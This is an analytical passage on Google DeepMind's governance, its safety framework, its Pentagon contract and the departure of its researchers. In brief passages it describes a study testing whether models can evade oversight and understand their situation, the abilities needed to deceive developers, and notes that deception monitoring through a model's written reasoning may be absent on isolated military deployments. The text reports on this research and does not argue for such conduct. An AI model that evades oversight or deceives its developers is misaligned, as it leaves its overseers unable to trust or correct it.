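The position is coherent and may be right for a laboratory that cannot stop its rivals, but Google is one of the reasons those rivals hurry. OpenAI sped up after Gemini 3, just as Google had sped up after ChatGPT. When Fortune's interviewer suggested that the 2014 sale had helped create OpenAI, Hassabis spoke of "butterfly effects" and partly credited AlphaGo's victory. The premise that speed serves a good outcome is the weakest of the four, because even Hassabis thinks slower AI development would have been safer.

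### Isomorphic Labs and Discovery Loop

Google has let other AI companies separate from it. In 2021, the year Google ended the talks about DeepMind's independence, DeepMind set up Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic, mostly at night. It is an Alphabet company, but it raised $600 million in 2025, and its agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis could bring in up to $3 billion if the work succeeds, according to The Next Web. In February 2026 it had about 17 drug programmes, and Hassabis hoped to move towards clinical trials by the end of the year.

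The objections that Google's executives had raised to a separate DeepMind don't apply to Isomorphic, because it has customers outside Google and search doesn't depend on it. It also needs far less money than a laboratory that trains the largest models. Its separate status fits the resource argument, since a drug company can manage without Google's full backing while an AGI laboratory perhaps can't. But it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Google lets go of what it doesn't need to control.

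A better test is Discovery Loop, the independent company that Jeff Dean founded in August 2026 with Google as an investor and cloud provider. Three other senior researchers joined him, including Oriol Vinyals from Google DeepMind and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. According to Axios, Dean said that outside a public company they "might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". DeepMind's founders had wanted much the same freedom. Dean knew Google's computers as well as anyone, and he evidently thought he could use them as a customer.

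It is too early to say whether he was right. Discovery Loop is a few months old, and it aims at scientific discovery, which may need less computing power than a race to AGI. Google also gave up much less than DeepMind's founders had asked for. Dean and his colleagues could resign at any time, and Google kept Gemini, its code and nearly all the staff. Under Project Mario, Google would have had to give up a whole laboratory, including work it later used to build Gemini. But Google has now agreed to invest in an independent AI company and supply its computing power, so it can't object to that arrangement in principle.

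## The argument that influence inside Google is safer than an independent board

Even if building AGI requires Google's money and computers, someone must still be able to stop Google from misusing it. During the negotiations, Hassabis wanted a board with outside members to have that power. He later decided that a trusted leader inside the company would protect safety better, and he explained his reasons to Mallaby. If he is right, DeepMind lost much less than it seemed to when the talks failed.

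### Hassabis's case against boards

Hassabis concluded that "Safety isn't about governance structures", a line that Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, quotes in a post reprinted in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, an online commentary. Hassabis doubted that directors would "do the right thing when it came to the crunch", a remark that Turner (2026) quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He also thought that people who write rules years ahead of a technology will set the wrong limits. And he believed that bargaining over control destroys trust, because each side spends its time guarding against the other. He wanted to put the energy spent on the "trustless negotiation" into "creating real trust". A leader whom Google's executives trusted would take part in their decisions and could act on the facts at the time.

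Suleyman reached a similar conclusion, although he had once been the founder who most wanted binding rules. The two men disagreed about much else, so their agreement is some evidence for the view. But by the time Mallaby's book came out, Hassabis was a senior executive at Google and Suleyman was one at Microsoft. Turner also points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Pichai had refused him the alternative. That timing is a reason for suspicion, though Hassabis may also have learned from six years of failure.

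Hassabis makes a good point about rules, which the 2014 sale terms illustrate. They gave the Ethics Board control over AGI, which did not exist, and their military ban covered technology from DeepMind, but two laboratories later built Gemini. This is an argument against fixed rules, though, and a board can decide each case as it comes up, which is useful when nobody can write the rules in advance. So the case against boards depends mainly on the claim that they fail under pressure.

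Some evidence also supports the point about trust. Two years after the talks ended, Pichai put Hassabis in charge of both of Google's AI laboratories, and he later added the remaining model-building teams and the Gemini app. He is unlikely to have done this for someone who was still raising money to leave. Trust did give Hassabis more power for a few years, probably more than the 3-3-3 board would have given him over Google's AI as a whole.

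### Three oversight bodies that failed

DeepMind Health's review panel could criticise the company in public, but it could not stop anything, including Google's takeover of the health team. Its record is therefore weak evidence about boards with real powers.

Google's own attempt at outside oversight was even shorter-lived. In March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on difficult questions about AI. One of them was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than two thousand Google employees signed a petition against her because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One of the other members withdrew, and Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

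The council could only advise, so it could not have held back a product even if it had succeeded. Its collapse is still a warning to anyone designing a board, because Google could not find eight outsiders its own staff would accept. DeepMind's founders would have needed three independent directors and, under the split plan, six trustees as well. They might have had similar trouble, particularly with retired politicians.

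OpenAI's board is the hardest case for supporters of independent oversight, because it had the power that the other two bodies lacked. It ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying, with few details, that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, including one of the four directors who had voted against Altman. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

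Hassabis had predicted that a board would not do the right thing in a crisis. OpenAI's directors did act, rightly or wrongly, and had the votes to fire Altman, but they could not enforce their decision because Microsoft controlled the computers and the staff preferred Altman. The 3-3-3 board would have had a similar problem, since Alphabet would have controlled DeepMind's budget however the directors voted.

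Even if a board loses a fight over the chief executive, other people can still enforce the organization's legal duties. After its board's defeat, OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could step in because a charity was involved. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Two of these bodies failed because the companies that created them gave them no power. OpenAI's board had power and still failed, which shows that a board needs secure funding and the support of at least some of the staff as well as a charter and a vote. Those requirements are demanding, and the founders' plans for DeepMind might not have met them. But these failures do not show that boards are futile.

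### Whether a leader would do better

In some ways an insider is better placed than a director. Directors meet a few times a year and depend on managers for information. A chief executive can notice a problem early and ask for another test, or delay a launch by a week, without starting a fight. A board's tools, such as a veto or a dismissal, are drastic, and it may hesitate to use them until it is too late. Altman's return also suggests that real power in an AI company belongs to the leader the staff will follow. Hassabis believed roughly the same thing.

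Altman, however, used that power to keep his job, and another leader who has it may not use it for safety. Turner argues that a person with influence inside the company faces "exactly the same crunch" as a board, but with no transparency and worse incentives. A leader owns shares in the company, has friends among the other executives, and identifies with the company, while an independent director has fewer of these ties.

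Google can also replace a leader more easily than it could have replaced an independent director under a binding agreement. An executive who objects too often may lose his position, so he has reason to save his objections for the worst cases. Every case can then seem like one he should let go, because a worse one may come next year. Directors face the same temptation, but those who don't want a career at the company have less to lose.

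Hassabis could have had both influence and formal oversight. Under the 3-3-3 plan, he would have run the laboratory and sat on its board. Turner's 25-page proposal to Google, from March 2026, would have combined them in another way. Google's chief scientist would have appointed a seven-seat body, with two seats for the cloud division, to review sensitive contracts. It could have delayed a contract by at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would have disclosed that they had done so.

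This was far weaker than anything the founders had asked for, and it left every final decision with Google. Turner writes that he sent it to Hassabis on 1 April, that Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, and that they never gave him an assessment. If influence works, a modest proposal that had the chief executive's attention should have received at least an answer, though there may have been a good reason, unknown to Turner, why it didn't.

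### The Frontier Safety Framework

The strongest evidence for influence is the Frontier Safety Framework, the laboratory's rules for handling severe risks from its models. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and was the third of the leading AI companies to adopt such rules, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was the latest on the laboratory's list, *Frontier safety*, that summer.

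The rules centre on what Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls critical capability levels. A model reaches one when it has the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody added protections. The routes include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Other levels cover models that can speed up AI research, because this could make every other risk harder to manage.

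Before the first public release of a new frontier model, the laboratory tests how close the model is to each critical level. An alert threshold is meant to warn staff before the model reaches that level. Staff then plan protections, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or making it harder to steal. If the model reaches a critical level, they write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels, which catch significant risks at a lower level of ability.

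These are detailed rules, and the laboratory wrote them while Hassabis ran it. But Google decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable, and it may consider what other public models can do. Google DeepMind reasons that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with few protections, releasing another probably adds little risk. That is sensible for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the problem when it writes that some protections only work if the whole industry adopts them.

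Google must have the protections against misuse in place before it releases a model to the public, but not before it uses the model internally. If a model could accelerate AI research, the protections must also be in place before high-risk internal use. Neither requirement applies to further development. The outside review judged version 3.1 an improvement but called its new governance section thin, and noted that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

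The framework consists of rules written in advance, which is somewhat at odds with Hassabis's doubts about such rules. The laboratory dealt with this by revising them three times in less than two years. An independent board could also have revised its rules. The main difference is that Google DeepMind can relax its own without anyone else's consent.

### Published safety research

Google DeepMind has also published a good deal of safety research that outside researchers can use. In 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a free set of tools for studying the inner workings of its smaller open models. In 2025 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, set out the laboratory's technical plans.

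Also in 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at the laboratory published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They designed tests of whether a model can get round oversight and understand its own situation, two abilities it would need to deceive its developers. None of the models they tested showed a worrying level of either. Version 3.1 of the safety framework has a tracked level for the same two abilities, so the laboratory has put at least some of this research into its rules.

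It is hard to say how much of this work is due to Hassabis's influence. He hired or kept many of the people who do the research, and a chief executive with no interest in safety might have given them far fewer computers. But Anthropic also publishes a great deal of safety research without belonging to Google. The research shows that safety work can survive inside Google, but it doesn't show that influence inside the company protects safety better than an independent board would.

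### A standards body for the whole industry

In July 2026 Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a new American body to test the most powerful AI models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay most of the costs. At first they would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

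Hassabis wanted the board of his proposed global AI watchdog to have an independent majority and to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He had spent months discussing the plan with the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

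Hassabis had said that safety isn't about governance structures, yet his proposal for a national body was a fairly detailed one. The two positions can be reconciled, because a national body would bind every laboratory, while a board at DeepMind would have left its rivals free to carry on. Hassabis also wanted the tests updated often, perhaps every quarter, which answers his worry about drawing lines in the wrong places. But he was again relying on independent experts to do the right thing under pressure, this time from the whole industry. If they can withstand that, it is not obvious why nine directors in London could not have stood up to Google.

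*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* collects many of the doubts other people had about the proposal itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the tests found a model dangerous. Eli Tyre asked whether a company could escape the tests by keeping a powerful model for its own use. But Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the framework.

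In September 2026 Hassabis also backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI companies to slow down. He deserves credit for doing so publicly while Google was trying to catch up. But Amodei runs an independent company, so a leader evidently does not need a post at Google to be heard on the subject. And by then Hassabis no longer had the final say over how fast Google DeepMind moved.

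### The end of the weapons pledge

In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology "violating internationally accepted norms". It removed both promises in February 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* notes that Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI, and that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its safety framework on the day of the announcement.

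Hassabis defended the decision in interviews over the next two months. He told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" but that the world had. Democratic values were under threat, he said, and companies such as Google had a duty to help where they were especially capable, for example in defending against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Powerful models had also become widely available, so a refusal by Google would do less to restrict access to the technology than it once would have. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He said he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to weigh such questions.

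Two months later Time asked him whether he had compromised on the promise about military use, made when DeepMind was sold, in order to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied, and said "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risks.

This is partly right, because the 2018 document did contain such a test. But it also contained flat prohibitions, which applied regardless of the benefits, and Google had deleted them. Turner objects that people commit to principles in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later. The old pledge also didn't rule out the work Hassabis said he wanted to do. When Google adopted it in 2018, Pichai wrote that the company would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, among other things. Hassabis's good reasons for helping democracies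 defend themselves did not justify dropping the ban on weapons.

As far as anyone outside knows, Hassabis agreed with the decision, though critics of influence often treat it as a defeat for him. His agreement would also be a problem for the influence argument, because the protection depends on the leader's views, and a trusted leader may keep his seat and still change his mind. In 2018, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and DeepMind itself had all signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. A charter that required the consent of outsiders would at least have forced Google to persuade them too.

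### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they assessed the risks of their most powerful models.

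In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay, Fortune reported. Google said that the March release was experimental and that fuller documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It also said it was meeting its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. However, Google had offered the experimental version free to Gemini app users within days, and a model can do harm even if its developer calls it experimental.

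The delay was short, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. It is still useful evidence because Hassabis had more control here than in most disputes. His laboratory had built the model and wrote its safety reports, and the app team had reported to him since October 2024. He probably could have insisted on releasing the model card on the first day. Competition seems to have pressured a leader with influence inside Google much as he expected it to pressure a board.

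### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Defense Department use Gemini for classified work. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended an existing contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that the department may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and a department official confirmed the wording about lawful use.

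eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which draws on The Information, quotes the contract's main clause on limits. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

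In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) cites experts who say the clause on surveillance and weapons in Google's deal places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told her that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine its assurances.

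Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to be among a broad group of companies supporting national security, in areas including logistics, translation, cybersecurity and the defence of critical infrastructure. It described the arrangement as access to its ordinary commercial models on standard industry terms. It also said it still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. According to TechSpot, Hassabis said he was comfortable with Google's position because it made sense to support democratically elected governments in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

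Refusing the Pentagon's terms would have been costly for Google. When Anthropic insisted on its own limits, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. Google had more to lose because it sells far more than AI to the government. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had also already accepted similar terms. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the contract he proposed, but he thinks Google should then have walked away.

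Developers increasingly look for deception by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Turner expects the military to run Gemini on isolated computers, where by default no trained staff would read this reasoning. He is guessing about the setup, and Google's statement also mentions access on its own infrastructure. But if he is right, Google's safety researchers won't be able to see some of the most sensitive uses of Gemini. It is also unclear whether the filters that Google must adjust on request include any that its safety framework depends on.

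Kirsch called the contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's decision to rely on trust instead of governance. Turner likewise asks what Hassabis's influence inside Google produced, since the staff who raised ethical concerns did not get a single binding provision. If Hassabis tried to get one and failed, he had little influence on a question he had cared about since 2014. If he did not try, the safeguard depended on views that he no longer held, or held less firmly. The result is poor by the standard of the founders, who had made a military ban a condition of the sale, though people who think Google was right to sign will see no failure in either case.

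### What influence may have prevented

The public record probably understates Hassabis's influence, because an insider's lost arguments can lead to contracts or products that everyone sees, while the ones he wins often leave no visible result. He may have delayed dangerous models, obtained more computers for safety research, or talked Pichai out of a worse agreement with the Pentagon. Turner allows that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but adds that the final terms were close to the worst Turner had thought possible.

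In one refusal that became public, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a competition for a $100 million Pentagon prize to develop swarms of drones that obey spoken commands. It did so after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. So someone at Google can still refuse a weapons project. But reports of the withdrawal do not connect it to Hassabis, and $100 million is a tiny sum for Alphabet. It was also clear before Google entered that the contest was about weapons, whereas under the classified agreement Google may never learn that an officer has used Gemini to choose a target, so its reviewers would have no chance to object.

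Secrecy can be used to excuse the thin record of influence inside Google, but it is also a weakness of that approach, because outsiders and most of the laboratory's own staff cannot tell a leader who quietly prevents harm from one who prevents nothing. The split plan would have at least partly addressed this, because DeepMind meant to publish the trustees' decisions. Google could do something similar now by reporting how often its reviewers block or change a project, without naming the customers.

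### After Hassabis stepped down

The argument for influence inside Google was always partly about Hassabis. Many people were willing to trust a founder who had worried about AGI since before 2010 and had fought his own employer over it. But since August 2026 he has only advised the laboratory, and Kavukcuoglu has had the final say.

Hassabis may keep much of his influence in his new job, especially if it depended mainly on private conversations with Pichai. Pichai still wants his advice on AGI, and Hassabis may have more time to give it now that he has fewer managers to supervise. Even before the change, some staff questioned how present he was. Turner told Axios that Hassabis was a less consistent presence for his employees than Altman or Amodei seemed to be for theirs, and an engineer told Nolan that he had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area. Google replied that Hassabis was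 often in the London office and regularly visited California.

But an adviser can only persuade. Kavukcuoglu may turn out to be just as careful, but he did not spend six years trying to limit Google's control, and he has said much less in public about the dangers of AGI, so outsiders have less reason to rely on him.

Hassabis had already seen how quickly this kind of protection can disappear. In DeepMind's early years at Google he relied on his friendship with Page, and then Page handed Alphabet to Pichai. A board has rules for filling an empty seat, and under the 3-3-3 plan DeepMind, not Pichai, would presumably have chosen Hassabis's replacement.

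## How researchers who came for the science responded

Few of DeepMind's researchers took part in the argument over boards and charters. Many had joined because the lab let them do academic work on a company's budget. For them, the merger mattered mostly because it changed what they could study, how many chips they could get and when they could publish.

### What drew them to DeepMind

*Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) quotes a former employee who had worked with the ethics team as saying that DeepMind "bought academia". The early premise, this person said, was that researchers would only do research and would not have to make money. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding a company, said it had asked senior researchers and engineers to "replicate an academic setting within industry", and that AlphaGo and AlphaFold had needed such a setting.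 DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to Zeta Alpha, an AI search company.

DeepMind's famous projects took years but not many people. The paper on AlphaFold2, the version that won the Nobel prize, listed 29 authors. Personal loyalty mattered too. David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, knew Hassabis from university and was one of the first employees. John Jumper wrote that Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that DeepMind used to brag that nobody ever left.

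Google Brain attracted people for somewhat different reasons. DeepMind had always been fairly top-down, whereas Brain's researchers chose their own projects with little supervision. Each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price moved with demand. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack AI systems, joined Brain after his doctorate in 2018. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he called it a dream job because he could work in the open on the problems he thought most important. In the 2023 merger, DeepMind's researchers lost their distance from Google's products, while Brain's lost much of their freedom to choose projects.

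### Priorities set from above

Bloomberg's June 2024 article on the merged laboratory, carried by Bloomberg Law as *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory*, drew on interviews with about two dozen Google employees, only some of whom complained. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, some researchers resented guidelines that they felt management had forced on them, and two people said the pressure was causing fatigue. Hassabis told Bloomberg that launching products with such a strange technology was "an interesting learning curve for all of us", but this did not address the concerns of people who had not wanted to launch products.

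As early as 2023, a former research scientist told Smith that he had left partly because he didn't know whether his fundamental research would survive the demand for commercial results. DeepMind's head of communications, Dex Hunter-Torricke, replied that the company's work reached billions of people through Google's products and produced leading scientific breakthroughs, and that it was still attracting the best talent. A former engineer made the same complaint more bluntly in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). People who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, the engineer said, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

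Hassabis may have agreed with these researchers more than he said publicly. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* relays a report by The Information, based on insiders, that he disliked the commercial focus and had considered leaving Google before the merger. He reportedly later reorganised parts of the laboratory to restore the standing of pure research. This account is second-hand and doesn't fit easily with his public pride in the laboratory's "shipping culture", but it is consistent with his decision in 2026 to stop running the laboratory.

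The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team and reassigned most of the original paper's authors. Some moved to product work on Gemini, but many stayed in science, going to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American, for its article *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, that many of the moves were more than a year old. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, was not surprised by the decision, because the team had achieved its goal. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose work helped prepare the way for AlphaFold, said she would have done the same.

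They are probably right about the team. It is less clear whether DeepMind would start another project like AlphaFold today, with no product in view and several years of work ahead. Scientific American also mentions reports that Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google, although Hassabis has praised Google's executives for agreeing to it immediately.

### Computing power

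In the summer of 2025 Andrew Dai, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could identify the leader. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but he concluded that he would never get enough chips for it at Google, so he left and founded a company. His account appears in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article that draws on current and former employees, four of them named.

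All four had left. Dai said that individual researchers still shared a pool of computing power, but that it shrank whenever Google trained a large model. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one training run, and some people gave up on their work. Those who wanted more chips learned to propose short projects that might improve the next version of Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that researchers who joined the big training run got chips, promotion and a share of the credit, while those who stayed out risked getting no chips.

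Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of computing power for AlphaGo and later worked on Gemini, the laboratory's main project. But he complained that Google devoted too little to post-training, the stage at which developers refine a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. He thought reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, was the next frontier, and he left with a colleague in 2024 to pursue it.

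Anna Goldie's account suggests that computing power at Google was not simply scarce. When she planned to leave, Google offered her more of it to stay, so managers could evidently find chips for someone they were afraid of losing. She left anyway, obtained about as much elsewhere as Google had offered, and said she no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

These witnesses are more credible than most in this story because they spoke under their own names and described particular events. But Dai, Antonoglou and Goldie all run start-ups that need to recruit researchers from places like Google, so they benefit if people believe start-ups offer more freedom.

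CNBC reported a further grievance in August 2026: Google Cloud was selling chips to Anthropic, whose models Google's researchers were supposed to beat (The Next Web, *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*). One source told CNBC that Google allocated computing power years ahead among research, products and cloud customers but could change its priorities with little notice (The Decoder, *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*).

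Google told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing customers' needs against long-term research. Pichai has said that computing power for the most advanced models is the company's first priority. That is a fair answer to the criticism that Google deprives its laboratory of computing power to please cloud customers. But it also more or less agrees with Dai and McGrath's complaint that the chips went to Gemini and little else.

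### Limits on publication

DeepMind once vetted papers for fear of scaring the public, but by April 2025 its reason was commercial. Seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication.

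The laboratory also reportedly withheld some papers because of their findings. Researchers said these included papers in which Google's own models did badly and papers about weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This is more serious than the embargo, because other scientists can still check a paper that comes out six months late, even if it has lost its novelty. If a company publishes only the flattering results about its own models, outsiders can't tell how selective the record is.

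DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. The reply was too general to show whether DeepMind had suppressed any particular paper.

Carlini had announced his departure a month before the Financial Times story. The programmer Simon Willison, summarising Carlini's post (Willison, in *Career Update*), attributed the departure partly to the friction Carlini met in publishing after Brain joined DeepMind. Carlini had more reason than most to mind this, because his field consists largely of finding weaknesses in AI models. He argued that no single organisation could make AI safe and secure, and that researchers therefore "need to talk about what we're doing". He went to Anthropic, which also sells AI models, so he does not seem to have objected to commercial work as such.

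Hassabis has touched on an argument for publishing less. In January 2026, he discussed with Semafor how the industry's retreat from open research was among the things slowing AI down, which might act as a natural guardrail. That argument could justify an embargo on a new training method, but not holding back a paper on Gemini's faults.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold as readily under the new rules. She may be right about the mood at DeepMind, but the reported embargo covered commercially sensitive generative AI, and DeepMind might well have approved a protein paper.

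### Noncompete terms

Researchers in London who were unhappy about all this could not always move straight to a rival. Some DeepMind contracts barred staff from working for competitors for months after they resigned, and some senior people had to wait a full year on paid leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). The evidence comes from former employees who spoke anonymously to Business Insider and from a public post by Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft. One of the former employees suggested that the delay put off new employers, asking, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?"

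De Freitas wrote that a DeepMind employee contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape these terms. He was an executive at a company that hired from DeepMind, and the terms made his recruiting harder. Google said its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used noncompetes "selectively" to protect its legitimate interests.

English law allows noncompete clauses if they are reasonable. California does not enforce them, and since 2023 its ban has also covered agreements made elsewhere. DeepMind's London staff were therefore less free to leave than Google's staff in Mountain View, and some researchers in Britain considered moving to California to escape their clauses. The clauses also weakened the threat to leave and start a new laboratory, the only one that had influenced the talks over independence, because a new laboratory would struggle if its senior scientists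 could not start work for a year.

### Counting the departures

The best numbers come from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the movement of technical talent and gave its results to Nolan in August 2026. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but excluded managers, executives, interns and all non-technical or customer-facing staff.

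| | Hires for each departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 12 in the second quarter of 2023, about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not reported |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% |

DeepMind was still growing, but it was losing far more people relative to its hiring than before. Its share of the hires that these companies made in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major laboratory in any region. The share fell partly because the market grew and rivals opened offices in DeepMind's home region. Research and engineering hiring across the sector rose by about 23 per cent a year. If it rose that fast in this region too, DeepMind's hires there fell by roughly 30 per cent over three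 years, a serious decline but a smaller one than the fall in its share.

The starting ratio of 12 to 1 may also be unusually high, because the merger took place in that quarter, the second of 2023, and Zeki may have counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals. The last quarter was only about half over when Zeki compiled its data. Public profiles miss some people and can be months out of date, particularly when someone is sitting out a noncompete. These problems probably don't account for the whole fall from 12 to 2, but they make its exact size uncertain.

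Zeki's results give little indication of why people left. Tom Hurd, its founder, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. It also coincided with the merger, the growth of Anthropic and a bidding war for researchers. The leavers' specialisms do not fit a simple account of scientists leaving because DeepMind had turned to products. DeepMind gained ground in machine learning for science and in robotics. It lost ground in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, whose specialists made up 19.2 per cent of leavers in the past year but only 15.6 per cent of joiners. Because two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, it probably still hired more of these specialists than it lost.

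The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, and 13 of them have left DeepMind, including Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who all went to Anthropic in the summer of 2026. That is about 11 per cent a year over the five years since the paper came out, which is not a high rate for some of the most sought-after people in the field. But Jumper led the work, and losing him and two of his colleagues in one summer was a heavier blow than the average implies.

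DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's questions about Zeki's findings. A few weeks earlier, however, Google had told Axios that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and that more than 90 per cent of people offered AI jobs accepted. Zeki's and Google's figures may both be accurate. Zeki's ratio can fall because a company hires less, even if no more people leave, and Google's figures cover AI staff across the company. But Google did not give its attrition rate, and the half-year ended before Dean and his colleagues left. The acceptance rate also excludes researchers who never applied.

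In June, Hassabis said on stage in Cannes that his lab had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" in the field and won its "fair share of the top talent", according to Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*. The lab had once won about half of the top talent in Europe.

### Four prominent departures

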